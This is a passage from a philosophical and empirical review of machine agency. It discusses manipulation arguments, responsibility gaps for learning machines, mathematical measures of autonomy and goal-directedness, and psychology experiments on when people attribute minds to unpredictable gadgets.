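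Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, thinks the version with the button does differ from the ordinary one, because Plum does not decide to kill anyone in it. He compares this version to an example by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and then produces the nerve impulses to carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but only because the neurophysiologist chose to move it. On Buckareff's account, agents must form an intention in response to reasons and then guide what follows until they have carried it out. Plum forms an intention to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists guide the rest. If they had only given him an implant to replace damaged brain tissue, he would still be making his own decisions.

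Pereboom thinks that Plum remains an agent when the button makes him more selfish, just as people remain agents when hearing that the home team has lost makes them more selfish for a while. Buckareff answers that nobody is using the loss to steer those people towards a particular decision. But that difference doesn't seem to settle whether *Plum* acts. If a stray electrical pulse had exactly the same effect on his reasoning as the button, his contribution to the decision would seem to be the same.

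This disagreement leaves Ernie's agency intact, because Diana finishes her work before he exists. Buckareff suggests that such cases compromise only free agency, if they compromise agency at all. The same distinction applies to machines. If an operator adjusts a chess engine's scoring before every move so that it picks the one she wants, the moves may well be hers. If she wrote the engine last year and has since worked out everything it will play, the engine still chooses the moves by comparing positions. Under the source condition, she would have a better claim to the moves if she had supplied each one, as the grandmaster did in his book.

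The philosopher Helen Steward would deny that even Ernie acts. As Buckareff explains, she takes acting to mean settling whether something will happen, and in a deterministic universe the past has settled everything. On her view, no deterministic machine is an agent. A programmer's failure to foresee what such a machine does would not make it an agent, because the past would still have settled what it does.

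The first inference also wrongly assumes that only one agent can bring about an outcome. If a man hires a killer, both are responsible for the death. Likewise, Diana and Ernie both brought down the firm, she by creating him and he by stealing. Buckareff notes that several philosophers see a significant difference between Ernie and ordinary people, because Ernie carries out Diana's plan. Deery and Nahmias have tried to answer manipulation arguments with a theory of an action's causal source. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, argue that the theory either has counterintuitive implications about responsibility or fails to answer those arguments. But even if Ernie carries out Diana's plan, he may still act himself, just as an employee does when carrying out a manager's plan.

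### When nobody foresaw the harm

In 2004, Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument about unforeseen behaviour. We normally hold makers and operators responsible for machines because they can know and control what their machines do. According to Popa's summary in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, learning machines weaken this basis in several ways. Programmers no longer know the exact code that runs and cannot check it for errors. The machine's surroundings come to shape its behaviour more than its initial state does. Programming, training and use are no longer clearly separate, and no person can control each operation. Matthias concluded that a *responsibility gap* is likely, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

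One of his examples is a robot toy that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. If nobody could have foreseen the injury, it follows at most that no human is responsible. The gap argument can't show that the toy is responsible, because then there would be no gap. Nor does it follow that the toy acted, since avalanches and faulty printers also surprise people without acting. If the toy did act, that is because it was pursuing a goal, such as keeping the child entertained.

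Makers may also foresee more than the argument suggests. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, recall that IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. They consider such odd outputs rare but almost impossible to eliminate. A company that knows this can predict that its machine will make some mistakes, though not which ones. Likewise, someone who lets off fireworks in a dry field is responsible if a bush catches fire, even if they couldn't have predicted which one.

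This reply works best when the harm is of a familiar type. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, discusses harder cases, in which people were careful and still did not foresee the harm. In one, David, a care home manager, introduces robots that help residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make the robots safe, and each robot adjusts its pressure and speed to its user. One day a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination causes the robot to pull too hard and too fast, wrenching Tom's shoulders and wrists.

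Porter accepts that in cases like this nobody had the knowledge and control that responsibility usually requires. She denies that this leaves a gap, because people decided to delegate the task to the robot, and responsibility can be traced to that decision. Some of them made it on the spot, as David did, while others designed the system or approved it for this use. The harm is *attributable* to all of them, meaning that it gives us a basis for judging them morally. They are not necessarily to *blame*, but Porter would blame them if they had been negligent, if they had left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the robot served no purpose that justified imposing the risk on people like Tom.

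Porter's account gives Tom particular people who must explain why they exposed him to the risk, even though none of them foresaw the injury. A defender of the gap could object that this keeps the word "responsibility" but gives up what people wanted from it, because nobody is to blame for Tom's serious injury if David and the developers weighed the risks properly and the robots are worth having. But nobody is to blame when a careful surgeon's patient suffers a rare complication either, and we don't attribute that harm to the scalpel.

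### Whose goals the machine pursues

Popa argues that the gap appears only because people look at a machine's operations and ignore the human goals behind them. Popa's main example is an app that uses machine learning to monitor users' mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that no programmer listed, and it may set itself smaller goals along the way. But it does all this to get users to seek help, a purpose its designers chose. Popa grants such a system *minimal agency*, which Barandiaran and colleagues define by three conditions: it is distinct from its surroundings, it does something by itself, and it does so according to a goal or norm. But Popa thinks only more advanced agents, such as human adults, pursue goals of their own.

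Matthias's other example is a Mars rover that learns its own way of exploring and falls into a hole. Popa answers that the fall frustrates the purpose people built the rover for, so they should have given it suitable sensors or a second machine to help it out. Popa concedes that they might not anticipate the first fall, but says they should allow for such falls in later designs. This is sensible engineering advice, but it does not settle who is answerable for the first fall. Popa also agrees with Matthias that people should not be blamed for what they could not fully control, and proposes that designers and the institutions that approve such machines share responsibility. This proposal answers Matthias better than the fact that the goals are human.

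It is also unclear how far a goal's origin determines whose goal it is. Diana gave Ernie the nature from which all his goals developed, and had her own purpose in doing so, yet he stole for his own reasons and may never have heard of her. Popa could reply, as Fung did about children and ChatGPT, that Ernie can revise his goals while the app cannot. But that difference does not depend on what anyone foresees.

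*AI Narrative Breakdown* replies to the second inference more broadly, attributing the behaviour of all current AI systems primarily to design decisions, random factors and errors. It also attributes the crashes that automated high-frequency trading caused in 2012 to complex randomness or error rather than intention. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers and operators modify it, as they would any tool. On this view, calling the system an agent diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build or buy it for their own ends.

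This is right about the trading crashes, since a chain of automatic sales is not a plan, even if it surprises everyone. But the general claim is too broad to show that a system is not an agent. Ernie still acts, even though everything he does results from Diana's design decision. An explanation that covers design, chance and error would fit any behaviour a machine could produce, even if everybody agreed that the machine was an agent. The worry about companies is more serious, but it concerns who answers for the harm. Porter shows that we can hold companies to account without first settling whether their machines act.

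### Acting, answering and having made the thing

Tom's injury shows that three questions need separate answers: whether the machine acts, whether it is answerable for what it does, and whether its maker is answerable. People often expect the programmer's foresight to settle all three together.

Whether the robot acted depends on what caused the movement, as in Wong's contrast between a learned output and a glitch. The robot may have misread how Tom liked to be lifted, or a cable may have snapped, and an engineer might have foreseen either cause.

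Being answerable for an action takes more than performing it. A fox that kills a hen acts, but nobody thinks it is answerable for the killing. Porter thinks that autonomous systems have enough agency to cause serious harm without human intervention, but that today's systems have too little to bear any responsibility for it. She allows that future systems might learn to behave in genuinely altruistic ways, and could then share a small part of the responsibility with the people who delegated to them. This test for responsibility doesn't depend on whether anyone foresaw the behaviour.

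Vallor and Bekey think that humans are always accountable in some sense for the effects of AI systems because, unlike our children, these systems are deliberately designed. Diana deliberately designed Ernie too, so by this standard she is accountable for the theft. She would also be in a poor position to blame him for it. Todd has argued that the best explanation of a designer's lack of standing to blame is that people like Ernie are not blameworthy at all. *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* defends compatibilism against this argument and explains the lack of standing differently. The employer, who had no part in creating Ernie, may still have standing to blame him.

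A maker's foresight mainly affects how responsible the maker is. If the developers of Tom's robot had discovered in testing that a loud engine could make it pull too hard, and had sold it without telling anyone, they would be far more to blame than the careful developers in Porter's story. The robot would have done the same thing to Tom in both cases.

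## Mathematical measures of autonomy and goal-directedness

So far, we have used judgment to decide whether a movement like that of Tom's robot came from the machine in the right way. Several researchers have tried to calculate this instead. Some measure how far a system's own states determine what it does next, and others measure how well a goal accounts for its behaviour.

### A coin, a relay and a toggle

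Measures of self-determination rely on two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* is an observer's uncertainty about something, measured in bits. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands the same way has an entropy of 0, as Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, explain. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

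I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once the observer knows Y. If a lamp is on half the time, an observer who knows only that has one bit of uncertainty about whether it is on. If the lamp is on exactly when its switch is down, knowing the switch's position reduces that uncertainty to zero.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, used these quantities to propose a tentative measure of autonomy. Their idea was that an autonomous system's environment does not determine what it does, but its own states do. If S is the system's current state, S′ its next state and E the environment, the measure is

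A = I(S′;S|E) = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E).

The measure is H(S′|E), the uncertainty about the system's next state given only the environment, minus H(S′|S,E), the uncertainty that remains when the system's current state is also known. The full version uses several past states of the environment, but one is enough for simple cases.

Suppose three machines each have a light that is on half the time. Every second, each machine receives an outside signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of the machine's state. The first machine, the coin, ignores the signal and sets its light at random. The second, the relay, sets its light to match the signal. The third, the toggle, ignores the signal and flips its light every time.

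| Machine | Uncertainty of someone who knows only the signal | Uncertainty of someone who also knows the current state | Autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Relay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toggle | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Someone who knows only the signal is equally uncertain about the next state of the coin and of the toggle, so unpredictability from outside doesn't distinguish them. The measure does distinguish them, because also knowing the current state removes all of that uncertainty for the toggle and none for the coin.

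For any deterministic machine, the current state and the environment together fix the next state, so H(S′|S,E) is zero and A equals H(S′|E). The autonomy of such a machine is then its unpredictability to someone who can see its surroundings but not its state. The machine may still be predictable to someone who knows its state. The toggle gets the highest possible score for a machine with two states, even though its programmer, who knows its state, can predict everything it will do.

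The toggle is hardly an agent. If someone holds its light on for a minute and then lets go, it carries on switching without making up for the lost time, because its switching serves no goal. So a high score is not sufficient for agency.

### Who switched the lamp?

The measure also gives a full bit to a lamp with a push-button. Each press switches the lamp on or off. If someone presses the button in half of all seconds, at random, a person who knows only about the presses can't tell whether the lamp will be on, but a person who also knows its current state can. The lamp therefore scores the same as the toggle, although it changes only when someone presses the button. Krakauer and colleagues call such cases complementary or synergistic, because neither the system nor the environment alone is enough to predict much.

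We could leave out the environment and use the mutual information between the system's successive states, A* = I(S′;S). This gives the lamp 0 bits and the toggle 1 bit, as we would hope. But if the relay's signal repeats its previous value 90% of the time, A* gives the relay about 0.53 bits for merely copying the signal, while the original measure still gives it 0.

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the system can't influence its environment and the two don't combine as they do in the lamp. They recommend A* when the system fully controls its environment. If each influences the other, researchers can't tell from observation alone which one caused a correlation between them. If they know how the parts interact, they can use a "causal" version of the measure, but it can't separate the system's contribution from the environment's when the two produce an effect only in combination.

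Anil Seth proposed a related measure, G-autonomy, in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). It is the extent to which a system's own past improves predictions of its future, compared with predictions from the environment's past. The underlying method comes from the economist Clive Granger. In the version that Vančo (2012), in *Quantification of causal interactions in complex systems*, describes, researchers fit two linear equations to a series of measurements, one of which has an extra source of information. They then take the logarithm of the ratio between the variances of the two equations' errors. For G-autonomy, the extra information is the system's own past:

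G = ln (error variance without the system's past ÷ error variance with it).

The coin's past doesn't reduce the errors, so the ratio is 1 and G is 0. A relay that occasionally miscopies its signal also scores 0. A toggle that fails to switch one time in a hundred scores about 3.2, and the score rises without limit as the toggle becomes more reliable. The push-button lamp scores 0 because a linear equation can add the effects of the button and the lamp's current state but can't represent how the state changes the button's effect. In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy.

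Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, use a tape player as a more awkward example than the toggle. It does not respond to a musician who plays along with it, and an observer who has heard the tape often enough can predict its output perfectly from its past output. The tape player should therefore count as highly autonomous, which Bown and Martin call an affront to our instinctive understanding.

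They suggest two ways to avoid this result. One is to measure different things, such as whether the player is running, which tape is in it and how loud it is, none of which the player controls. The choice of timescale also affects measured autonomy. From one second to the next, we can't predict a driverless car's speed from what its passenger is doing. Over an afternoon, we can predict very well where the car will be from the passenger's instructions to go to the café, the school and the shops. The car's autonomy is high on the first timescale and low on the second, and both calculations are correct.

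The other is to add a rule that a completely predictable system is not autonomous. Bown and Martin quote a passage in which Bertschinger and colleagues extend this idea to adaptive systems. Someone who knows what would be best for an adaptive system in a given environment may be able to predict its behaviour from the environment alone, so Bertschinger and colleagues require an autonomous system to be able to pursue different objectives in the same environment.

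Under this condition, being predictable from its goals counts against a system's autonomy, whereas Dennett treated such predictability as the mark of a system with beliefs. The condition would exclude a chess engine that can only try to win. But it concerns what the system can do, so a system might meet it even if an observer knows its current objective. Bown and Martin also doubt that predictability would expose a system that only plays back recorded music, since a tape could hold an enormous variety of music.

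### Ninety-seven networks that behave alike

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared many of these measures on machines whose workings were completely known. The machines were simulated neural networks with sensors, motors and up to four internal units. They evolved to follow a path on which symbols marked when to turn left or right. Each symbol's meaning was fixed in one version of the task, but in two harder versions the meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so a network could do best by discovering and remembering them.

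Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version of the task and kept the 97 final networks that completed every path. Of these, 50 came from the easy version, and 31 and 16 came from the harder ones. Although they all succeeded, their internal wiring differed greatly. In some, signals between units ran in one direction only, while in others the units formed loops.

Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, calculated over four past steps of sensor input, was close to 0 bits for the networks with fixed symbols and about 1 bit for the others. It hardly varied among networks that had evolved on the same version of the task. Albantakis thinks the bit probably represents a network's memory of which symbol means left. The measure therefore reflected what the task required more than how a particular network worked. Bertschinger (2009) had also reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

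To calculate the causal version, Albantakis put each network into every state it could be in, including states that never occurred during the task. This time the scores varied widely among networks that had evolved on the same version of the task. Another measure, of how much a network's internal units rather than its sensors caused its movements, also varied widely and did not correlate with the other proposed measures of autonomy. Albantakis concludes that two systems can behave equivalently and still differ greatly in autonomy.

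If that is right, an observer can't tell how autonomous a machine is just by watching it, whether or not it surprises them. But this conclusion partly depends on which measure we choose. Someone who thinks autonomy is a matter of behaviour could say that the causal measures measure something else, such as how intricate the wiring is. The comparison doesn't settle this, because there is no independent list of autonomous machines to check the scores against.

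The remembered bit also shows a problem with discounting the environment. A network learns what a symbol means from its surroundings, so the bit might disappear if the measure took account of enough past sensor input. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise in the system's own units. The delivery robot that learned to avoid a crowded corridor became more autonomous by Boden's standard. But a complete record of everything that happened around it that year might be enough to predict its choice without looking inside, and the measure would then not count what the robot learned as autonomy. Albantakis argues that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and should not be discounted altogether.

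### Does autonomy require undecidability?

A machine does not score higher on any of these measures for behaviour that remains unpredictable to an observer who knows its state. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, does require some unpredictability of this kind. In that model, a software agent is autonomous in some respect, such as how it moves around a computer network, only if it can choose between policies nondeterministically. A deterministic part of the program picks a policy, and a random part then keeps it, replaces it or cancels it. Sanchis says the agent would be "a simple program" without the random part and would behave chaotically without the deterministic part.

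This excludes both the coin and the toggle, but might admit a combination of the two. Suppose that each second a toggle has a random 10% chance of staying as it is instead of switching. The randomness helps to free the toggle from outside command by Sanchis's standard, but it reduces the toggle's autonomy from 1 bit to about 0.53 by Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, because the toggle's own state now determines less of what it does.

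Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that even a deterministic agent must be unpredictable, for reasons of logic rather than chance. Azadi defines an autonomous agent by three conditions:

- Its internal states do not depend solely on its immediate inputs.
- Its own internal logic helps to generate its actions, so that outside stimuli do not fully fix them in advance.
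- It can both read from and write to its environment.

Azadi then states three main theorems. The first is that any autonomous agent that aims to achieve arbitrary goals must be *Turing-complete*, meaning that, given enough memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. The second is that every autonomous agent has some *undecidable* question about its future, such as "Will it ever reach a state of this kind?" A question is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for every starting state. The third is that when a question about an agent's long-term behaviour is undecidable, its behaviour from some starting states is *computationally irreducible*, so nobody can predict it much faster than by running the whole process.

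Turing-completeness does imply undecidability. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop. If an agent can run any program, a procedure that always predicted whether the agent would reach a certain state could also determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

The first theorem is much weaker. To prove it, Azadi takes an agent that meets the three conditions and defines its internal rules so that it imitates a universal computer. This shows only that some agents that meet the conditions are Turing-complete. If we give the toggle a sensor and let it record each reading on a strip of paper whenever its light is on, it seems to meet the conditions too. Its next state doesn't depend on its inputs, its state helps to determine what it writes, and it reads from and writes to its surroundings. Yet it has only two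 internal states and one fixed routine. Azadi could reply that the toggle does not aim to achieve arbitrary goals, but neither does a bacterium or a person. The second theorem omits this qualification.

Even if the theorems were correct, they would show only that autonomous systems are undecidable. Azadi also concludes that unpredictability is "constitutive" of being a truly autonomous agent, and that undecidability distinguishes autonomous systems from others. That would require at least that undecidable systems are also autonomous, and they often are not. One of Azadi's own examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 is Turing-complete, so some questions about its future are undecidable, but it does not pursue any goal.

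The argument is also hard to apply to real machines, because their memory is finite. A deterministic machine that has finitely many states and receives no input must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats. In principle, anyone can find out whether it will ever reach a given state by running it until it repeats. For the toggle this takes two steps. For a machine with 300 bits of memory it could take about 10⁹⁰ steps, which is impossible in practice, but the question is still decidable. Azadi's proof avoids this limit by letting the agent use its environment as unlimited memory. The undecidability is then a property of the agent combined with an endless environment, which no actual machine has. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources.

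Undecidability also doesn't imply that a given program is unpredictable. No single procedure can determine for *every* program whether it will stop, but anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and ends will stop. Undecidable questions are also about whether something will *ever* happen. A programmer usually wants to know what her machine will do this afternoon, and she can often find out by running a copy.

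Computational irreducibility comes closer to what people mean when they say that a programmer can't foresee what her machine will do, since it implies that she has no shortcut to finding out. But it doesn't follow from undecidability in the way Azadi argues. Even if she could directly calculate the machine's state at any future time, she could still check one time after another for ever without learning that a certain state will never occur. Azadi's formal definition requires the shortest program that produces the outcome to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own rule is a program that produces the outcome, and it stays the same length however long the process runs.

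Azadi, citing the biologist Johannes Jaeger, denies that any AI system can have genuine agency, but this does not follow from the theorems. A program that can run other programs is as good a candidate for undecidability as an organism, so if undecidability made something an agent, Azadi would have reason to count some programs as agents.

### Scoring a machine by its goals

Other researchers start from Dennett's idea that agents are what we can predict from their goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn it into a competition between two kinds of explanation. One kind treats a system as a *device*, which reacts to its inputs according to fixed rules. The other treats it as an *agent*, which usually chooses whichever action best serves some goal. An artificial observer begins by giving the two kinds equal probability, watches what the system does, and then applies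 Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices, so the observer does not need to know the system's goal or rules in advance.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ sets of rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 900 times more probable on the agent explanation than on the device explanation. The observer also classed the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although it could have got there in 36, because that balloon was so hard to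 reach by simple reactions.

Three other paths resemble the toggle, the relay and the coin. When the triangle ran in circles, the observer was almost certain that it was a device, since a short list of reactions explained everything it did. The same was true when it followed the walls, although an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid them. When it moved at random for 100 steps, neither explanation worked well, but the observer still gave a 92% probability that it was a device. The random path was by far the hardest to predict, but this did not make the triangle look like an agent.

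Orseau and colleagues also discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It can play at a high level by only reacting to the position on the board. If it always plays its preferred move and we treat the board as its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues' measure would give it 0, because the position determines its move, as in a very complicated relay. But describing it as trying to win is much simpler than listing its vast number of apparently arbitrary internal settings. A thermostat is a borderline case because the descriptions "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple.

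The results depend on which goals the observer considers. If "be in the opposite state from a second ago" were an allowed goal, the toggle would be as borderline as the thermostat. The results also depend on the observer's knowledge and computing power, as Orseau and colleagues intend, since they call the result a subjective probability. An observer with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device by including in the description a general-purpose program that works out what best serves a goal. This program adds a fixed length to the description, however long the observer watches. Nozick's Martians would therefore have only a limited reason to prefer the agent explanation, while a human observer, for whom calculation takes more effort, would have a much stronger one.

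In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose defining agents without reference to an observer, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. To test whether a system is an agent, researchers draw a diagram of what causes what, and add variables that represent how each thing depends on its causes. They then change how the system's actions affect an outcome, and check whether the system changes how it chooses its actions.

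A mouse that learns to turn left for cheese would have learned to turn right if the cheese had been on the right. The coin, the relay and the toggle would behave the same way whatever their lights were connected to, so none of them is an agent. Nor is a thermostat wired to a cooler by mistake, since it will keep making a cold room colder. But the electrician who installed it would have wired it differently if she had known it was connected to a cooler, and a chess engine that can no longer learn may be the product of training that would have adapted to different rules. Whether a machine is an agent therefore depends on whether we count the process that made it as part of the system.

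Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by treating all its options as equally likely. Suppose cheese appears at random on the left or right and a mouse can see where it is. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese improves our predictions by 1 bit per choice, the maximum for a choice between two options. If the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the improvement is about 0.53 bits, and if it chooses at random, there is no improvement.

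On this scale, the coin scores 0 for any goal. The relay scores 0 for the goal of keeping a room warm if its light has no effect on the temperature, but 1 bit for the goal of matching its signal. The toggle scores 1 bit for the goal of differing from its previous state. We learn little from these high scores, because someone chose the goals to fit the machines, as with Dennett's lectern. To avoid this, researchers need to choose the goal before looking at the behaviour, or penalise explanations that rely on complicated or contrived goals.

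A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. A weak chess player who very much wants to win may choose moves that look almost random. Tom Everitt and colleagues addressed this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which measures how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a given goal. They estimated each model's abilities from subtasks and compared its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should have allowed. Most of the models they tested performed below that level.

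These goal-based measures differ in whether a programmer's foresight matters. Suppose she runs a copy of her chess engine and learns every move it will make. Her knowledge is irrelevant under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't affect how the engine would respond to different rules. It doesn't change MacDermott and colleagues' score either, since they compare predictions based on the goal with a blind guess, not with the best prediction anyone could make. But on Orseau and colleagues' approach, an observer who already has the code may find the device explanation simpler. The programmer could then be right to call the engine a device, even though the visitor playing against it, who knows only that it keeps winning, would be right to call it an agent.

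## Experiments with written descriptions of machines and agents

Orseau and colleagues' artificial observer had no stake in whether the triangle was an agent, but people often care about such judgments because they want to know what the things around them will do next. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, for example, the psychologist Nicholas Epley says that drivers draw no conclusions about a car that starts, but when it fails to start, they attribute a mind to it and get angry with it.

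In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a theory of when people engage in *anthropomorphism*, which is ascribing humanlike mental states to something that is not human. They argued that it depends on how readily the thing brings to mind what people know about human beings, how much people want company, and *effectance motivation*, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces this last term to the psychologist Robert White, who used it in 1959.

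Suppose a printer keeps stopping halfway down the page. Its owner wants to know what it will do next, but she knows very little about printers. She knows a lot about people, so she treats the printer as if it wanted something, such as a rest between pages. This helps her guess when it will stop, and she feels less helpless.

The theory is a detailed version of the trigger claim, that surprise leads people to attribute agency. It doesn't imply that people see a mind in everything they fail to predict. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) note in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* that a thing must first be able to remind people of a human, and that people may use another idea to make sense of it if that idea fits better. Most people have the idea of chance to explain dice, which may be why dice don't usually seem like agents.

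There was already some evidence for the theory. In *The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects*, Barrett and Johnson (2003) used real moving marbles, whereas earlier researchers had mostly used shapes on a screen. People who could not control the marbles described them with more of the words we use for agents than people who could. But Waytz and colleagues object that Barrett and Johnson only counted these words, so the people without control may simply have said more.

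In a 2008 study by Epley, Waytz and others, participants judged two dogs, one of which a separate group had rated as less predictable. Participants ascribed more humanlike traits, such as a conscious will, to the less predictable dog. Those who generally liked to be in control ascribed more of these traits to both dogs. However, the dogs may also have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness.

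### Troublesome computers and unpredictable gadgets

Waytz and colleagues ran six studies to test the theory more directly. In the first, 49 students rated how often they had problems with their computer and how far it seemed to have a mind of its own. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.52, so differences in reported problems accounted for about 27% of the variation in answers about minds. Another 63 students rated how far their computer behaved as if it had its own beliefs and desires. The correlation between these ratings and reported problems was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation.

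The weaker correlation is probably the more informative one. People say that a thing has "a mind of its own" when it won't do what they want, so students who gave their computer a high rating may only have been complaining about the same problems again. A remark about beliefs and desires is harder to read this way. But neither correlation shows that the problems caused the ratings, since students who knew little about computers might have had more problems and also been quicker to think of a computer as a person. Computer trouble is also unpleasant, and Morewedge had found in 2009 that people are more likely to blame intentional agents for bad events as well as for unexpected ones.

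The second study dealt with some of these problems by asking people about unfamiliar machines and varying only the descriptions. Waytz and colleagues asked 32 people to rate 30 robotic gadgets, which they said would soon be on sale. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Half of the participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed the snooze button. The others read that it would do one or the other, and that they could not predict which. Every participant read about 15 predictable gadgets and 15 unpredictable ones. The researchers told them to take the questions literally.

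Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The average was 2.02 for the unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for the predictable ones. Participants found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so the higher ratings weren't due to liking them more.

Another possible explanation is that unpredictable behaviour reminds people of human beings. Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement. When asked which kind would make a device seem more human, they were about evenly divided. These results make the explanation less likely and suggest that most people don't think being human means being hard to predict.

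A more serious difficulty is that the descriptions varied control along with predictability. The predictable Clocky did what its owner had told it to do, while the unpredictable one did something its owner had not chosen. The researchers checked their descriptions by asking participants how much control they would have over each gadget, but not how predictable it seemed. The average answer was 5.11 for the predictable gadgets and 2.85 for the unpredictable ones.

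People who gave the unpredictable Clocky a higher rating may have reasoned that something other than its owner must determine whether it runs or jumps. That reasoning concerns where the behaviour comes from, so it would fit the source condition better than the idea that an agent's behaviour must be unforeseeable. Two more versions of Clocky could help separate these explanations. One would always run away, and its owner could not change this. The other would have a random setting that its owner could switch on or off. People should ascribe more of a mind to the clock with the random setting if unpredictability matters most, and to the one that always runs away if control matters most.

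This matters less to effectance theory, because the theory is about the wish for control as well as the wish to predict. But it means the study can't show that unpredictability alone makes people see a mind.

### What the brain scans add

People may be speaking loosely when they say that a gadget has a mind. To check, Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people who were rating how much each of 32 gadgets had a mind of its own. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale and the predictable ones 1.58, a much larger difference than in the previous study.

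Rating the unpredictable gadgets produced more activity than rating the predictable ones in one cluster, centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Many earlier studies had found this region active when people think about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues found no increase in the other regions where they would have expected one if participants had merely been thinking about moving bodies or about unpredictability.

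The region is also active in other tasks, including processing rewards and noticing when a prediction has failed, so its activity alone doesn't prove that anyone was thinking about minds. Waytz and colleagues acknowledged this and looked for other regions whose activity rose and fell with the first region's. They found a network that earlier studies had linked to thinking about minds. But much of this network is also active when people are resting, so the scans support a literal reading of the ratings but don't establish it.

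The procedure may also have contributed to the larger difference in ratings. Before the scan, participants had to get full marks in a quiz about which gadgets were unpredictable, and during the scan predictable and unpredictable gadgets appeared against different background colours. Participants could easily have guessed what the researchers wanted to compare. They also rated only whether each gadget had "a mind of its own", the phrase easiest to take loosely. Four of the 23 participants gave every gadget the lowest possible rating.

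### A robot that answers at random

For the fourth study, Waytz and colleagues let people experience unpredictable behaviour instead of reading about it. At a science museum in Chicago, 55 visitors sat at a computer and typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. They could ask anything they liked. The computer ignored the questions and answered in a random order, but the proportions differed between groups:

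| Answers | How predictable the robot seemed (1 to 5) | How humanlike its mind seemed (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Five yes, five no | 2.42 | 1.87 |
| Eight yes, two no | 2.88 | 1.57 |
| Two yes, eight no | 3.79 | 1.26 |

As the theory predicts, visitors ascribed the most mind to the robot that seemed least predictable. But the robot that said yes and no equally often did not score significantly higher than the one that mostly said yes, so the result depends heavily on the robot that mostly said no. Its answers may have lowered its rating for a reason other than predictability. If a visitor asked whether Asimo had feelings or got bored, and it kept saying no, it was in effect telling the visitor that it had no mind.

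The robots also differed less than the labels "predictable" and "unpredictable" suggest. An answer that is yes half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is yes 80% of the time still has about 0.72 bits. None of the robots was trying to achieve anything, so visitors who thought the robot was giving its own opinions made the same mistake as the iPod's owner.

Visitors also rated how well they understood the robot's thought process. These ratings hardly correlated with how predictable the robot seemed, and they did not differ significantly between the groups. This counts slightly against Turing's 1952 suggestion that failing to understand a thing makes it seem to have a mind. However, Waytz and colleagues suspect that some visitors thought the question was about the computer's software.

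### Paying people to predict

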